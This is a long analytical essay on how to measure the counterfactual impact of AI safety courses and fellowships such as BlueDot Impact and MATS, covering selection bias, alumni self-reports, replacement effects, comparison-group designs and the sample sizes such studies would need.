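Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes a separate open call for career programmes, most of them outside AI safety, that drew 474 applications and led to 28 grants worth about $13 million. The funder's staff saw a "wide range" in how applicants monitored their outcomes and were considering a project to set clearer standards. One grant went towards measuring the long-term effects of a fellowship that places economists in governments. BlueDot Impact is not among the recipients named.

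In the same post, staff estimate that each dollar will create about $5,500 of social benefit, an average weighted by grant size across roughly 85% of the recommended grants. They call the estimates early and uncertain. They judged career-advice groups partly by how many people each would move into high-impact work for its budget, which is hard to estimate well for a group that barely tracks what happens to the people it advises.

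### A cost-effectiveness model of student programmes

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) sets out a model and its assumptions. The closest it comes to covering an ordinary reading course is ML Safety Scholars, an intensive summer course for students.

The model measures benefits in *quality-adjusted research years*. One is a year of work done today by a research scientist of average ability, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (the study of how to make AI systems hard to fool). The model estimates how much research the participants will do over their careers, adjusts it for their ability, productivity and the relevance of their topics, and discounts work done later. It then subtracts what they would have done without the programme.

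| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding one very able scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The model's early steps imply that ML Safety Scholars had about 55 participants, which works out to an average gain of about six weeks of research per participant, at a cost of $6,000 each. The 2022 alignment course cost roughly a tenth as much per person, so it would be about as cost-effective if it had a tenth of the effect, but nothing in the model shows whether it did.

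The cost is probably the most reliable input, since the Center for AI Safety ran the programme. The Center calls most of the other assumptions "first-pass guesses", made after brief thought and then adjusted to fit together. They include participants' chances of becoming researchers, their ability, and what they would work on with and without the programme. The model also counts a professor as ten research scientists and a PhD student as a tenth of a research scientist. One reader asked which critical inputs came from evidence, such as feedback surveys, and which came from the staff's own views. The question is fair because a table of results makes both look equally precise.

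Some of the comparison follows directly from these guesses. In the model, the funded scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, so one year of work counts as 100 before small deductions for time and productivity. Participants in ML Safety Scholars are given an average ability of about 0.9.

The estimates also depend heavily on when the research is done. In the model, ML Safety Scholars produces 340 research years before adjusting for productivity, people leaving the field and the lower value of later research, and 6.4 after. Research done a year from now is worth 20% less than research done today, so a year of work eight years from now is worth about a sixth of a year today. At a discount rate of 30%, which the Center for AI Safety also considers plausible, it would be worth about a seventeenth.

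A simplified example from the model shows how much the estimate depends on what participants would have done without the programme. Ten undergraduates join a programme that costs $200,000. Each has a 2% chance of a research career lasting 58 years, so the expected total is 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 years of safety research. The example assumes that they would have done no safety research without the programme, so the programme adds 58 research years per $1 million. If half of that research would have happened anyway, the result falls to 29, and if 90% would have, it falls to 5.8.

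The result is even more sensitive when a programme changes participants' plans only slightly. If participants would produce 20 research years with a course and 14 without it, the gain is six. If the correct figure without the course is 17, the gain halves. This is a concern for ML Safety Scholars, because the model assumes that the programme only slightly changed how relevant its participants' later research was. The Center for AI Safety found that two plausible views about which research is relevant could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold.

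The model would also miss much of the intended benefit of a reading course. It assigns no value to work by politicians or lobbyists, so a governance course that sent all its graduates into government would score close to zero.

### The dispute over unpublished reviews

Funders may know far more than they publish. In 2026, someone from MATS wrote publicly that Coefficient Giving had investigated the fellowship's impact in great detail several times and never shared the results. He expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees. He also argued that few outsiders could evaluate a safety programme as well, because doing so takes detailed knowledge of the research, and specialists disagree about whether some popular research directions help at all.

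Private reviews have other advantages. Hiring managers and mentors may speak more frankly about an alumnus if their comments will stay private. Open Philanthropy published only the top ten influences on each measure from its 2020 survey because it feared that readers would judge the low scorers more harshly than the evidence justified. It offered to discuss fuller results with people who needed them for their work.

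Critics replied that choosing between grants differs from measuring a programme's effect, and that independent evaluation protects against a funder's own mistakes. A team that has backed an organization for years has some motive to think it chose well. Outsiders can't check whether the funder's review used a sensible denominator or compared participants with people who had not taken the course. One critic asked Coefficient Giving to publish at least its rough estimates for grants above $10 million, which would include the 2025 grant to BlueDot Impact.

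The critics have the better case on publication, even if the private reviews are excellent. A funder could keep references and names confidential while publishing how many alumni it traced, what it counted as success and how many it thought would have entered the field anyway. The concern about unfair rankings is also weaker when a review covers only one organization, which can reply to it. Arb Research published its full range of estimates for AI Safety Camp, so readers who disagree with its preferred figure can see which assumption to change.

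## Self-selection and the limits of asking alumni what would have happened

An organizer who counts alumni in AI safety jobs, or a funder who asks alumni what helped them, still has to work out what those people would have done without the course. This is difficult because people who take a course differ from people who don't. Angrist and Pischke illustrate the problem in *The Experimental Ideal*, a chapter of their econometrics textbook, by asking whether hospitals make people healthier. In a 2005 US survey, 7,774 people who had spent a night in hospital in the past year rated their health at 2.79 on average, on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 90,049 who had not been in hospital averaged 2.07.

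The more likely explanation for those figures is that people go to hospital because they are already unwell, not that hospitals make them ill. Self-selection can bias the results of reading courses in the opposite direction. People who already want to work on AI safety sign up for these courses, so the courses can look effective even if they change nothing.

### The formula

The effect of a course on one person is the difference between what they would be doing in two years with it and without it. Nobody can observe both, so evaluators compare takers with non-takers, and Angrist and Pischke show that this comparison has two parts:

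observed difference = effect on the takers + selection bias

Suppose a course has no effect. Some people are keen on AI safety, and 40% of them get jobs in the field within two years whether or not they take the course. Others are curious, and 5% of them get such jobs. Of 100 people who take the course, 80 are keen and 20 are curious, so 33 get jobs in the field (32 + 1). Of 100 people who don't take it, 20 are keen and 80 are curious, so 12 get jobs in the field (8 + 4).

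| Term | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed difference | takers' share in the field with the course, minus non-takers' share without it | 33% − 12% = 21 points |
| Effect on the takers | takers' share with the course, minus what their share would have been without it | 33% − 33% = 0 points |
| Selection bias | what the takers' share would have been without the course, minus non-takers' share | 33% − 12% = 21 points |

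The takers' share without the course is the only number in the table that nobody can look up. The formula balances whatever that share is, because one part subtracts it and the other adds it.

A career count usually covers only people who took the course, so the organizer compares participants with themselves at the start. If none of the 100 takers had a job in the field when they applied, the organizer would see a rise from zero to 33, even though all 33 would have entered the field anyway. Treating the rise from 18 to 123 on the 2022 alignment course as the course's effect means assuming that none of the other participants would have entered the field within two years without it.

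Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2006) explain in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* that before-and-after comparisons greatly exaggerate the benefits of job training because people's earnings tend to dip just before they enrol, and many people's earnings would have recovered without help. People who apply to a reading course are often about to change careers, so before-and-after comparisons are likely to mislead in the same way.

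### Who applies and who gets in

Selection begins with the decision to apply. Bernardi wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they are already interested in the topic, "so you'll never know the counterfactual" of what they did because of it. This is true of any one person, but an evaluator can estimate the course's average effect on a group if there are similar people who did not take it.

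Bernardi also recalled that most participants had read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety before they applied. On the 2021 form, respondents put their chance of an AI safety career before the course at 57.5% on average. Even if they remembered that chance as higher than it was, they already had some interest in the field.

The research fellowship MATS found that 30% of its alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Critics have argued that people this motivated might well have become researchers on their own. Almost everyone on a free reading course also takes part without being paid, but giving up a few evenings is much weaker evidence of commitment than giving up months of paid work.

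Organizers then choose among the people who apply. BlueDot Impact rejects over half of the applicants to AGI Strategy and about 75% of those to Frontier AI Governance, and it favours people who are already taking action. Governance applicants should have started to engage with the subject and be able to name a concrete gap that the course would fill. They also need a plan more specific than applying for fellowships, which staff see in dozens of applications every round. BlueDot may still reject AGI Strategy graduates, especially if their main next step is to take another course.

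This is sensible as a teaching policy. A discussion among eight people suffers if three of them have little interest in the topic, and BlueDot Impact uses the application to judge how someone will contribute. Staff say most rejected governance applicants had chosen the wrong course, such as people who need to make a company's products comply with regulations. Rejected applicants can still study the free reading list.

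The same policy raises the placement rate even if the course adds nothing. Suppose 400 people apply, 100 of them keen and 300 curious, with the same chances as before. If staff admit everyone, 55 of the 400 (14%) end up in the field. If they admit only 100 people, 70 of them keen, about 30% do, roughly double the rate.

Whether this kind of screening also makes the course more useful depends on what staff select for. An applicant who is already building things and applying for jobs is likely to do well, but may need the course least. But someone that active can use a new idea straight away, while a passive reader may never use it. Of BlueDot Impact's criteria, asking applicants to name a concrete gap comes closest to selecting people the course would help rather than those who would succeed anyway.

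People in the field also disagree about which participants matter most. An organizer of another AI safety training programme has argued that the three best people in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, so the programme's main purpose is to speed up those three. One reply is that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so the programme may change more for someone near the admission cutoff. Both could be true if the course speeds up the best participants a little and brings in a few others who would not otherwise have entered the field.

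Selection continues after admission. BlueDot Impact had made 77 small grants by April 2026, mostly to course participants and facilitators, and staff sometimes approached people to suggest they apply for funding for work they were already doing. A grant like this may well speed up the work. But if grantees later did better than other alumni, the difference could reflect whom staff had noticed as well as any effect of the grants.

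### How much of the 2022 count the course could have caused

The career count that BlueDot Impact made for the 2022 alignment course gives a range of possible effects. Of the 342 people offered places, 85 entered the field as they had hoped to and 20 entered after expressing no such plan. If *a* is the share of the 85 who would have entered by January 2024 anyway, and *b* is the same share of the 20, then the course raised the proportion working in the field by

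[85 × (1 − *a*) + 20 × (1 − *b*)] / 342.

| Share of the 85 who would have entered anyway | Share of the 20 who would have entered anyway | People added by the course | Effect, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 105 | 30.7 |
| 60% | 25% | 49 | 14.3 |
| 80% | 50% | 27 | 7.9 |
| 100% | 0% | 20 | 5.8 |
| 100% | 45% | 11 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The result depends far more on the 85 than on the 20. Changing *a* by ten percentage points moves the result by 2.5 points, while the same change in *b* moves it by 0.6. But BlueDot Impact credits the course with bringing in most of the 20, and claims only that it helped the 85 enter earlier and do better work. Read strictly, its own account supports an increase of about 3 to 6 points.

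That estimate is probably too low. The 85 had only tentative plans, and people often abandon plans like that. A fair guess is that 60–80% of them would have entered within two years anyway, along with 25–50% of the 20, which gives an effect of roughly 8 to 14 points. Nothing BlueDot Impact has published rules out an effect of 3 or 20 points.

The bottom of the range could be below zero, because the formula assumes that the course discouraged nobody from working in the field. If five of the 219 people not found in the field would have been there without the course, every figure in the table falls by about 1.5 points. Leaving may have been the right decision for them, but it is a loss when the measure is the number of people in the field.

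Whether a large effect is plausible also depends on what participants received. BlueDot Impact describes its 2022 course as a static list of resources with a few open-ended discussion prompts. The team was short of facilitators and had little time to support the keenest participants individually. Such a course seems unlikely to have caused most of the 105 career moves. But newcomers at the time had few alternatives. According to Bernardi, the usual advice in 2020 was to read everything on a specialist forum and talk to researchers, so even a plain reading list could save someone months.

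Job growth could also explain the rise. Between January 2022 and January 2024, OpenAI released ChatGPT, AI became a regular news story, and the British government set up an AI safety institute. Someone who wanted to work on AI safety in early 2022 could apply in late 2023 for jobs that had not existed when the course began. If openings for newcomers tripled over those two years, the share of would-be entrants who found a position could have risen from, say, 10% to 30% with no change in the course.

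BlueDot Impact wrote in 2024 that graduates had "far more opportunities" than before and gave this as a reason to expect its current work to have more impact. More openings give a course more places to send people, but they also make it easier to enter the field without the course. The same growth has brought more fellowships, bootcamps and reading groups that a rejected applicant could join. A course can therefore place more of its graduates each year while making less difference to each of them.

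### Asking participants directly

The easiest way to estimate what would have happened without a course is to ask the participants. Those in the summer 2021 course overwhelmingly said it was two to ten times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. The organizers did not publish how many people gave each answer.

A ratio like this depends heavily on what the participant would otherwise have done. One participant thought they would have had a bit more downtime, while another would have spent a year or two reading technical papers now and then. The same course may be ten times as valuable as an evening of television but less than twice as valuable as an evening of careful study.

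Respondents put in 4.8 hours a week on average, or about 34 hours over the seven weeks of discussions. At the top of the range, where the course was ten times as valuable as whatever they gave up, that time was worth 340 hours of the alternative, or about two months of full-time activity. This would be an excellent result for a free course, but a much smaller effect than a change of career.

Answers to such questions are also often wrong. The best evidence comes from training programmes that admitted people at random, because researchers can then compare participants' beliefs about the programme with its effects. Smith and colleagues used an experiment on the Job Training Partnership Act programme, the main US training programme for disadvantaged people in the 1980s and 1990s. The experiment randomly assigned 20,601 applicants at 16 sites, usually with a two-in-three chance of being offered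 the programme. In follow-up surveys, interviewers asked participants whether the programme had helped them get a job or do better at work.

Smith and colleagues estimated the programme's effect on many subgroups by comparing the earnings and employment of people offered the programme with those of similar people who were not. If participants could judge the effect on themselves, people in the subgroups that gained most should have been the most likely to say it had helped. They found little sign of this. They also compared people at the same earnings rank in the two groups, and found that the relationship between estimated gains and saying the programme had helped was clearly positive for adult women, weakly positive for adult men and negative for male youths.

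Between 60% and 80% of participants said the programme had helped, whatever their earnings. More than half of those who earned nothing in the 18 months after assignment also said it had helped. Some of them may have expected benefits later or valued something other than pay, and the researchers' own estimates were imprecise. Still, an organizer who surveyed only the participants would have concluded that the programme worked for most people, including many who had not found work.

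Cruder indicators did predict the answers. People were more likely to credit the programme if their earnings had risen since they joined, or if they had received an expensive service such as classroom training rather than help with looking for a job. Smith and colleagues compare participants to amateur scientists who rely on simple before-and-after comparisons or on the common-sense theory that a bigger effort must produce a bigger result.

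Alumni of a reading course could easily reason in the same way. Someone who was a student when the course began and now works at a safety organization has made a large career change, with the course in between. The course also took weeks of effort and introduced them to people they liked. It would be natural for them to credit the course, even if a friend or the news would have led them to the same job.

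Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, compared participants' answers with estimated effects in three US experiments on work and training programmes. They found essentially no relationship in two of the experiments. In the third, a welfare reform in Connecticut, they found a modest positive relationship, mainly among older participants, and suspected that this was because the survey had asked a better question.

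Better questions may not be enough to get accurate answers from alumni about what would have happened. *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?* (McKenzie, 2018) surveyed people who had entered a business plan competition in which winners received $50,000 on average. It asked them to estimate the percentage chance that they would be running a firm if their result had been reversed, and how many employees and what monthly sales they would have. Winners overestimated how much winning had helped their firms survive and grow. Their answers also could not be used to identify which groups had benefited most.

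People sometimes judge a programme's effects accurately. The losers in McKenzie's study were reasonably accurate about how much winning would have raised their chance of running a firm, though they greatly overestimated how much the firm would have grown. Participants in a trial of business support for young people in Africa judged quite accurately how the support had affected what kind of work people did. Whether someone would have entered AI safety is closer to these questions about occupation than to a question about sales, so alumni surveys probably have some value. But McKenzie's winners, who are the closest match to alumni who got a place and did well, overestimated even how much winning had raised their chance of running a firm.

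The wording of a question can add to the exaggeration. In a MATS survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. Suppose 50% chose "possibly" and meant a 20% chance, while 28% chose "probably" and meant a 70% chance. The fellowship would then have caused about 30% of the publications (0.50 × 0.20 + 0.28 × 0.70), which is well under half the 78% figure.

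Gratitude for a free course probably biases answers in the same direction when the organizers ask the questions. An outside evaluator who promised not to share names with them would reduce this bias.

A better survey would ask alumni to imagine that the organizers had turned them down. It would then ask for the chance, from 0 to 100%, that they would be working on AI safety today, and if so, when they would have started. Organizers could also ask applicants to write down what they will do if they don't get a place. Hindsight can't affect those answers, but applicants may stress how much they need the course to get in, so staff would have to keep the answers separate from admissions decisions.

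### New entrants, earlier entrants and better work

A placement figure combines three possible effects. The course may have brought in someone who would never have entered the field, brought someone in sooner, or helped someone do better work. Suppose three alumni start AI safety jobs in January 2024. Without the course, Ana would have remained a software engineer, Ben would have started a year later, and Chloe would have got the same job on the same day but been 10% less useful in it. Over the next five years, the course adds five years of work from Ana, one from Ben and the equivalent of half a year from Chloe. The course therefore accounts for 6.5 of the 15 years they work, but the placement figure counts all three alumni equally.

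Each claim needs different evidence. For Ana, an evaluator needs to know whether similar people ever enter the field without a course, and for Ben, when they enter. For Chloe, someone who knows the field has to judge her work, and a job title won't help. The closest evidence to such a judgment for reading courses is Bernardi's recollection that people regularly told the organizers the course had raised the level of conversation in job interviews at leading alignment organizations. That is encouraging, but it is second-hand and could partly reflect stronger applicants.

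BlueDot Impact's report gives neither the number of months the 85 people saved nor a measure of the quality of their work. On its homepage, BlueDot Impact now promises to help people build a career in AI safety "fast", and cites its 25% placement claim as support. To show that the course speeds people up, it would also need to estimate how long the same people would have taken without it.

Earlier entry can be very valuable. Someone from MATS has argued publicly that the fellowship's main goal is to get talented people into the field as quickly as possible, not to find people who would never have entered. If advanced AI is only a few years away, a year's delay could use up much of the time in which safety research can help. At the 20% annual discount in the Center for AI Safety's model, moving a whole career forward by a year makes it 25% more valuable (1 / 0.8), even if the person does no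 extra work.

This is a good reason to value speed, but courses still need to measure it. In the MATS survey, 10% of alumni reported that the fellowship had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% reported a gain of one to six months. A reading course that mainly speeds people up could publish similar figures, preferably checked against when people who didn't get a place found their first jobs.

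### Whether someone else would have filled the job

The field gains little from an alumnus who entered it only because of the course if the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. Suppose ten alumni get jobs they would not have applied for without the course. Three of the jobs would have stayed vacant, and the other seven would have gone to runners-up who are 90% as effective. After a year, the field has gained 3.7 years of work (3 + 7 × 0.1), not ten.

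The gain also depends on what the runners-up do. It is larger than 3.7 years if some of them take other safety jobs that would have stayed vacant, but not if they return to their old careers. Some employers may also hire anyone who meets a certain standard, in which case an extra strong applicant adds a job without displacing anyone.

How much replacement matters therefore depends on what the field is short of. If organizations can't fill their vacancies, almost every qualified newcomer helps. But research fellowships were on course to produce an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, when the field had 2,000 to 3,000 full-time workers. The scarcest people may instead be senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. A 25-hour introduction can't give people that experience, but it may persuade some who already have it to move into the field.

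Replacement effects are probably strongest at the famous employers that organizers like to name. Anthropic and Google DeepMind attract many able applicants, so their second choice for a job is likely to be good. A small policy organization that needs someone who understands both export controls and computer chips may have no second choice. A placement there could therefore add more to the field, even though it would impress fewer readers.

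Employers could resolve much of the uncertainty about what would have happened otherwise. When an organization hires an alumnus, an evaluator could ask the hiring manager who else was in the final round and what the organization would have done if the alumnus had not applied. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has come close to this approach, noting that 15 of its headhunting placements involved organizations hiring someone they were not otherwise considering. Evaluators could also see where candidates are scarce from how long jobs stay open, how often employers readvertise them, and how many people apply for each.

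A course can also help employers without adding anyone to the field. A recommendation from someone who has watched a candidate argue about hard papers for several weeks may save an employer some of the time it takes to read hundreds of applications. BlueDot Impact advertises that hiring managers at all the major AI companies and governments recruit from its community. If so, some of the selection that biases estimates of the course's effect on participants is useful to employers. Evaluators could measure this benefit by asking hiring managers how much time and money they saved. But most of this value would come from BlueDot Impact's admissions process and introductions, which it could offer without teaching anyone.

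The worry about replacement applies least to alumni who start new organizations, because a founder creates jobs instead of competing for one. Marius Hobbhahn, who went through MATS, has said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would not exist without the program. Jesse Hoogland, who also went through MATS, thought that something like the research agenda of his group, Timaeus, would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year. Both founders' accounts are self-reports, with the weaknesses described above, although a founder usually remembers in some detail how an organization began.

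Founders can still displace other people, since they compete for grants and early employees. If a funder would have given the same money to another team, the gain is the difference between what the two organizations achieve. BlueDot Impact now backs founders directly, and once gave a participant in a startup programme $8,000 to leave and test an idea for an AI safety company. If the company succeeds, an evaluator will have to ask what the founder would have built instead, and whether the success was due to the course, the grant or the founder's existing plans.

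## Comparison groups: what has been tried and what a study would need

Participants often can't say what they would have done without a course, so evaluators look for a *comparison group* of people who did not take the course but resemble those who did. No AI safety reading course appears to have published a study with such a group.

### The 2026 audit

In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in the outcome audited 17 of the field's talent programmes. These included BlueDot Impact, but most of the others were research fellowships such as MATS, so the totals mostly describe fellowships rather than reading courses. The specialist used AI to find what each programme had published about its results, then checked every figure against the live page.

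| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or random assignment | 0 |
| Outcome measures fixed before a round began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate for the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Caveats alongside its headline figure | 2 |

Every programme that mentioned a counterfactual had estimated it by asking participants. The audit covered only published work, so some programmes or their funders may have done better evaluations without publishing them.

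AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Someone from MATS replied that the camp had done so because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes had little reason to. If that is right, funders could get more evaluations by asking for them. The audit also prompted ML4Good, a training programme outside the 17, to publish an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good plans to add a comparison group for its next round.

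The auditor argued that every programme already had a comparison group, because each one scores its applicants, rejects most of them and keeps their contact details. This is more accurate for reading courses now than it was in 2022, when BlueDot Impact accepted most applicants. It now rejects most of them.

BlueDot Impact has looked at rejected applicants at least once. After the March 2024 alignment course, Jones looked up a few of them and found that they were seriously trying to enter AI safety or had already done so. He took this as a sign that staff should have accepted them, but it also shows that some people enter the field without a place on the course. He did not say how many he checked, so readers can't calculate a rate.

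### A randomized trial of an online course

The closest completed study comes from animal advocacy. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes a randomized trial of an online course lasting about nine weeks, which covered effective animal advocacy, effective altruism and career strategy. Participants finished by making a career plan, some of them in a group workshop. The course was similar to a reading course in length, audience and aim, but had no weekly discussion.

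Of 321 applicants, the charity randomly chose 161 to invite onto the course and turned down the other 160. It had publicly registered its plans for the study beforehand. Six months after people applied, it surveyed both groups about their attitudes, career plans and other signs of progress. The invited group reported more change in their career plans than the other group, but the two groups' attitudes were no different.

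Many people in both groups did not answer the second survey, and more of them were in the group without a place. Missing answers can make a course appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a course has no effect, and 40 of the 160 people in each group change their plans. If 36 of those 40 answer in the course group, along with 64 of the other 120, then 36% of respondents in that group changed their plans. If only 20 of the 40 answer in the group without a place, along with 60 of the other 120, the figure is 25%, and the course appears to have added 11 percentage points.

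The research organization Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers still read the results as tentative evidence that the course helped. That reading seems a little generous, given which participants were missing from the data.

The charity also used LinkedIn to compare people's jobs when they applied with their jobs 7.5 to 13 months later. This avoids the problem of missing answers. Staff found the results promising but called the method subjective and the period short. Only 42 of the 161 people invited completed the whole course, so any effect on those who finished would look much smaller when averaged over everyone invited.

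### A survey of conference attendees

In *Case control survey of EAGx attendees*, Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) surveyed attendees of an effective altruism conference held in Melbourne in September 2023, once before the conference and again about six months later. They gave the same survey to people who had not attended, most of them recruited from a mailing list and Facebook groups. The survey had 20 numerical questions on topics such as donations, friendships, priorities and job applications. Both times, 78 people answered, 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees.

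At the start, attendees had been to more events, had more friends in the movement and gave less money than the other group. Fodor and Tidmarsh therefore used *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much each group changed. Attendees' average donations rose by 43 Australian dollars and the other group's fell by 1,263, so the estimated effect was 43 − (−1,263) = 1,306 dollars.

That was the only statistically significant result, and Fodor and Tidmarsh did not believe it. The survey asked about donations in the past six months, so anyone who gives once a year, near the end of the Australian tax year in June, would appear to have stopped donating by March. Without the donors who probably explained the drop, the difference shrank to 341 dollars and was no longer significant.

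A reader objected that such different groups should not be compared. The method allows for groups that start at different levels, but it assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the conference. That is doubtful when one group contains many students and the other more people with settled careers, because students are more likely to change jobs in any six-month period.

The study was also small. Another reader calculated that it had only a 23% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 points on its attitude and behaviour scales, and that it would need about 200 people in each group to raise this to 80%. Such a shift could mean that one person in five moved up a level, for example from reading an article monthly to reading one weekly. The conference team replied that it mainly hopes to change a few people's careers dramatically. If one attendee in ten made such a change, a sample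 of 38 would include about four of them.

The result is fair evidence that the conference did not greatly change most respondents' everyday habits. It is weaker evidence about reading courses, because many attendees already knew the movement well and had less room to change than newcomers. The evaluation cost about 10,000 Australian dollars, including 100 hours of work, so a reading course could easily afford something similar.

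### Following up rejected applicants

The cheapest study would use a course round that has already finished. Staff would first write down what counts as success. The auditor suggested full-time AI safety work 18 months after the admission decision. Researchers would then look up accepted and rejected applicants, using the same method for both groups, and compare those who had similar experience, career stages and plans when they applied.

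The last step can change the answer a lot. Suppose the 342 people offered places in 2022 included 240 with firm plans, of whom 45% entered the field, and 102 with vague plans, of whom 15% did. Suppose the other 108 applicants included 30 with firm plans, of whom 40% entered the field, and 78 with vague plans, of whom 10% did. The overall rates would be 36% and 19%, a gap of 17 points, but the gap among people with similar plans would be only 5 points.

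This method assumes that the researchers have matched people on everything that affects both admission and careers, which they almost certainly haven't. Jones noticed, for example, that strong participants had written clear applications, and employers value clear writing too. If the researchers don't score the writing, some of its effect on careers will look like an effect of the course.

Because staff try to pick the most promising people, the remaining bias probably makes the course look more effective than it is. A small gap would therefore be more informative than a large one. The estimate also applies only to participants who closely resemble some of the rejected applicants, which excludes anyone so strong that staff would never turn them down.

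### Comparing applicants at the admission cutoff

*Regression discontinuity* compares applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed out. Researchers have used it to study early-career research grants and a startup accelerator. Suppose a course scores applications out of 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. Researchers plot each applicant's later outcome against their score, then fit one line to the people below 70 and another to the rest. If the lower line reaches 14% at the cutoff and the upper line starts at 20%, the estimated effect is 6 percentage points.

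The method can work even if better applicants tend to have better careers. It assumes only that, if nobody had taken the course, career prospects would have risen smoothly with score, without a jump at the cutoff. The assumption fails if staff raise favoured applicants from 69 to 70, or if people above the cutoff also get something else, such as a grant. Researchers can look for these problems by checking whether unusually many scores sit just above the cutoff, and whether people on either side had similar experience when they applied.

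BlueDot Impact's records may not suit this method well. In March 2024, staff scored each application on several measures, then used some judgement to place it in one of five bands, from "strong no" to "strong yes". They usually accepted the top two bands and some of the "neutral" one. Five bands give too few points to fit a line, and staff did not choose among the "neutral" applicants by score alone. Researchers would need to recover the original scores, or staff would have to start using a finer score and stick to its cutoff.

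Applicants just above and just below an admissions cutoff would probably be quite alike. On the March course, 14% of participants rated "strong yes" submitted a high-quality project, compared with 12% of everyone else. Facilitators identified 11% of the "strong yes" group as promising, compared with 5% of the others. The ratings therefore had some predictive value, but they were too rough for a difference of a point or two to mean much.

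Even a perfect study would measure the course's effect only on people at the admissions cutoff. A funder could use that result to decide whether the course should take 20% more people, but would have to guess whether the strongest participants benefit more or less than people at the cutoff.

### A lottery or waiting list

Choosing participants by lottery would make those offered places and those turned away similar on average, so a study would not have to assume that they were. Staff would accept the strongest applicants as usual, reject the weakest, offer places to a random half of the rest, and follow both halves. Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested this for conferences, with about 60 borderline applicants.

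When places are assigned by lottery, researchers should compare everyone offered a place with everyone not offered one, whether or not they attended. Dropping the no-shows would leave only the more committed applicants among the winners, while the losers would still include everyone. Suppose 16% of the winners and 10% of the losers enter the field, a difference of 6 percentage points. If 75% of winners took the course and 15% of losers found an equivalent one, the lottery determined whether 60% of applicants took a course. Taking a course raised the rate of entry among those applicants by about 10 points (6 / 0.60), provided that winning or losing did not itself affect whether people entered the field.

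That condition may not quite hold. A reader of the conference study pointed out that missing an event others attend feels different from there being no event. If losing the lottery discourages people from working on AI safety, the comparison will overstate the course's effect. Winners may also take jobs that losers would otherwise have got, which widens the gap between the groups without adding anyone to the field.

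With a waiting list, everyone in the lottery still gets a place, but half of them start six months later. This works well for measuring knowledge or skill, because the waiting group can take the same test before starting the course. It is much less useful for measuring career changes, since the comparison ends when the second group begins and few people change fields within six months.

With a lottery and no waiting list, researchers can also tell whether a course adds people to the field or only brings them in sooner. If the share of people working in the field is 10 percentage points higher among lottery winners than losers after one year, but equal after three, the course only brought people in sooner.

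### How many people a study would need

The usual standards are 5% significance and 80% power. The first means that, if a course has no effect, a study will wrongly report one about one time in 20. The second means that, if the course has an effect of the size the study was designed for, the study will detect it four times in five. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately

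7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²,

where *p* is the share of the course group who enter the field and *q* is the share of the comparison group. The 7.84 comes from the two standards. In the table, *p* is 36%, as in the 2022 career count.

| Comparison group's rate | Effect, percentage points | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 14 | 160 |
| 26% | 10 | 330 |
| 28% | 8 | 530 |
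| 30% | 6 | 960 |
| 33% | 3 | 3,930 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people, because the formula squares the difference.

In 2022, BlueDot Impact made 342 offers, which left 108 applicants for comparison. If 36% of the first group and 23% of the second had entered the field, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.8 points. Multiplying that by 2.8 gives a smallest detectable effect of about 13 points. Accepting more people would hardly have helped, because with only 108 people in the comparison group, the smallest detectable effect would stay at about 12 points however large the course became.

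The 20 people BlueDot Impact credits to the course amount to an effect of just under 6 percentage points, which would take about 1,000 people in each group to detect. A comparison using the 2022 applicants would miss a 6-point effect about four times in five, and someone would probably misread that result as evidence that the course didn't work. The comparison would still be worth doing if the result were reported with its margin of error, about 10 points either way. It could rule out that the course caused nearly all of the 105 career moves, or show that rejected applicants had done surprisingly well.

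Sample size is much less of a problem today. BlueDot Impact trained 3,500 people in 2024. If it accepted half of its applicants, it also rejected about 3,500, and about three and a half months of applications could supply 1,000 accepted and 1,000 rejected applicants for a follow-up. A large reading course could therefore do the study alone, while most fellowships in the audit take far fewer people and would have to pool their data.

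A lottery would take longer because it uses only borderline applicants. Staff rated 25% of the people on the March 2024 course "neutral". If a quarter of 7,000 applicants a year are borderline, 1,750 could enter the lottery each year, and reaching the required sample of about 1,900 would take 13 months. The study might need fewer people, because borderline applicants may be less likely to enter the field and rarer outcomes vary less. Detecting a difference between 10% and 16% entering the field would require 490 people per group, or less than seven months of lotteries. With the 60 people in the conference proposal, a study could detect only an effect of nearly 30 percentage points or more.

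Regression discontinuity needs the most people. If scores are spread evenly and researchers fit a straight line on each side, the estimate at the cutoff is only as precise as one from a lottery with a quarter as many people. Detecting a 6-point effect would then take about 3,800 applicants on each side. With 1,750 borderline applicants a year, collecting that much data would take more than four years, so BlueDot Impact would do better to run a lottery.

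### Objections

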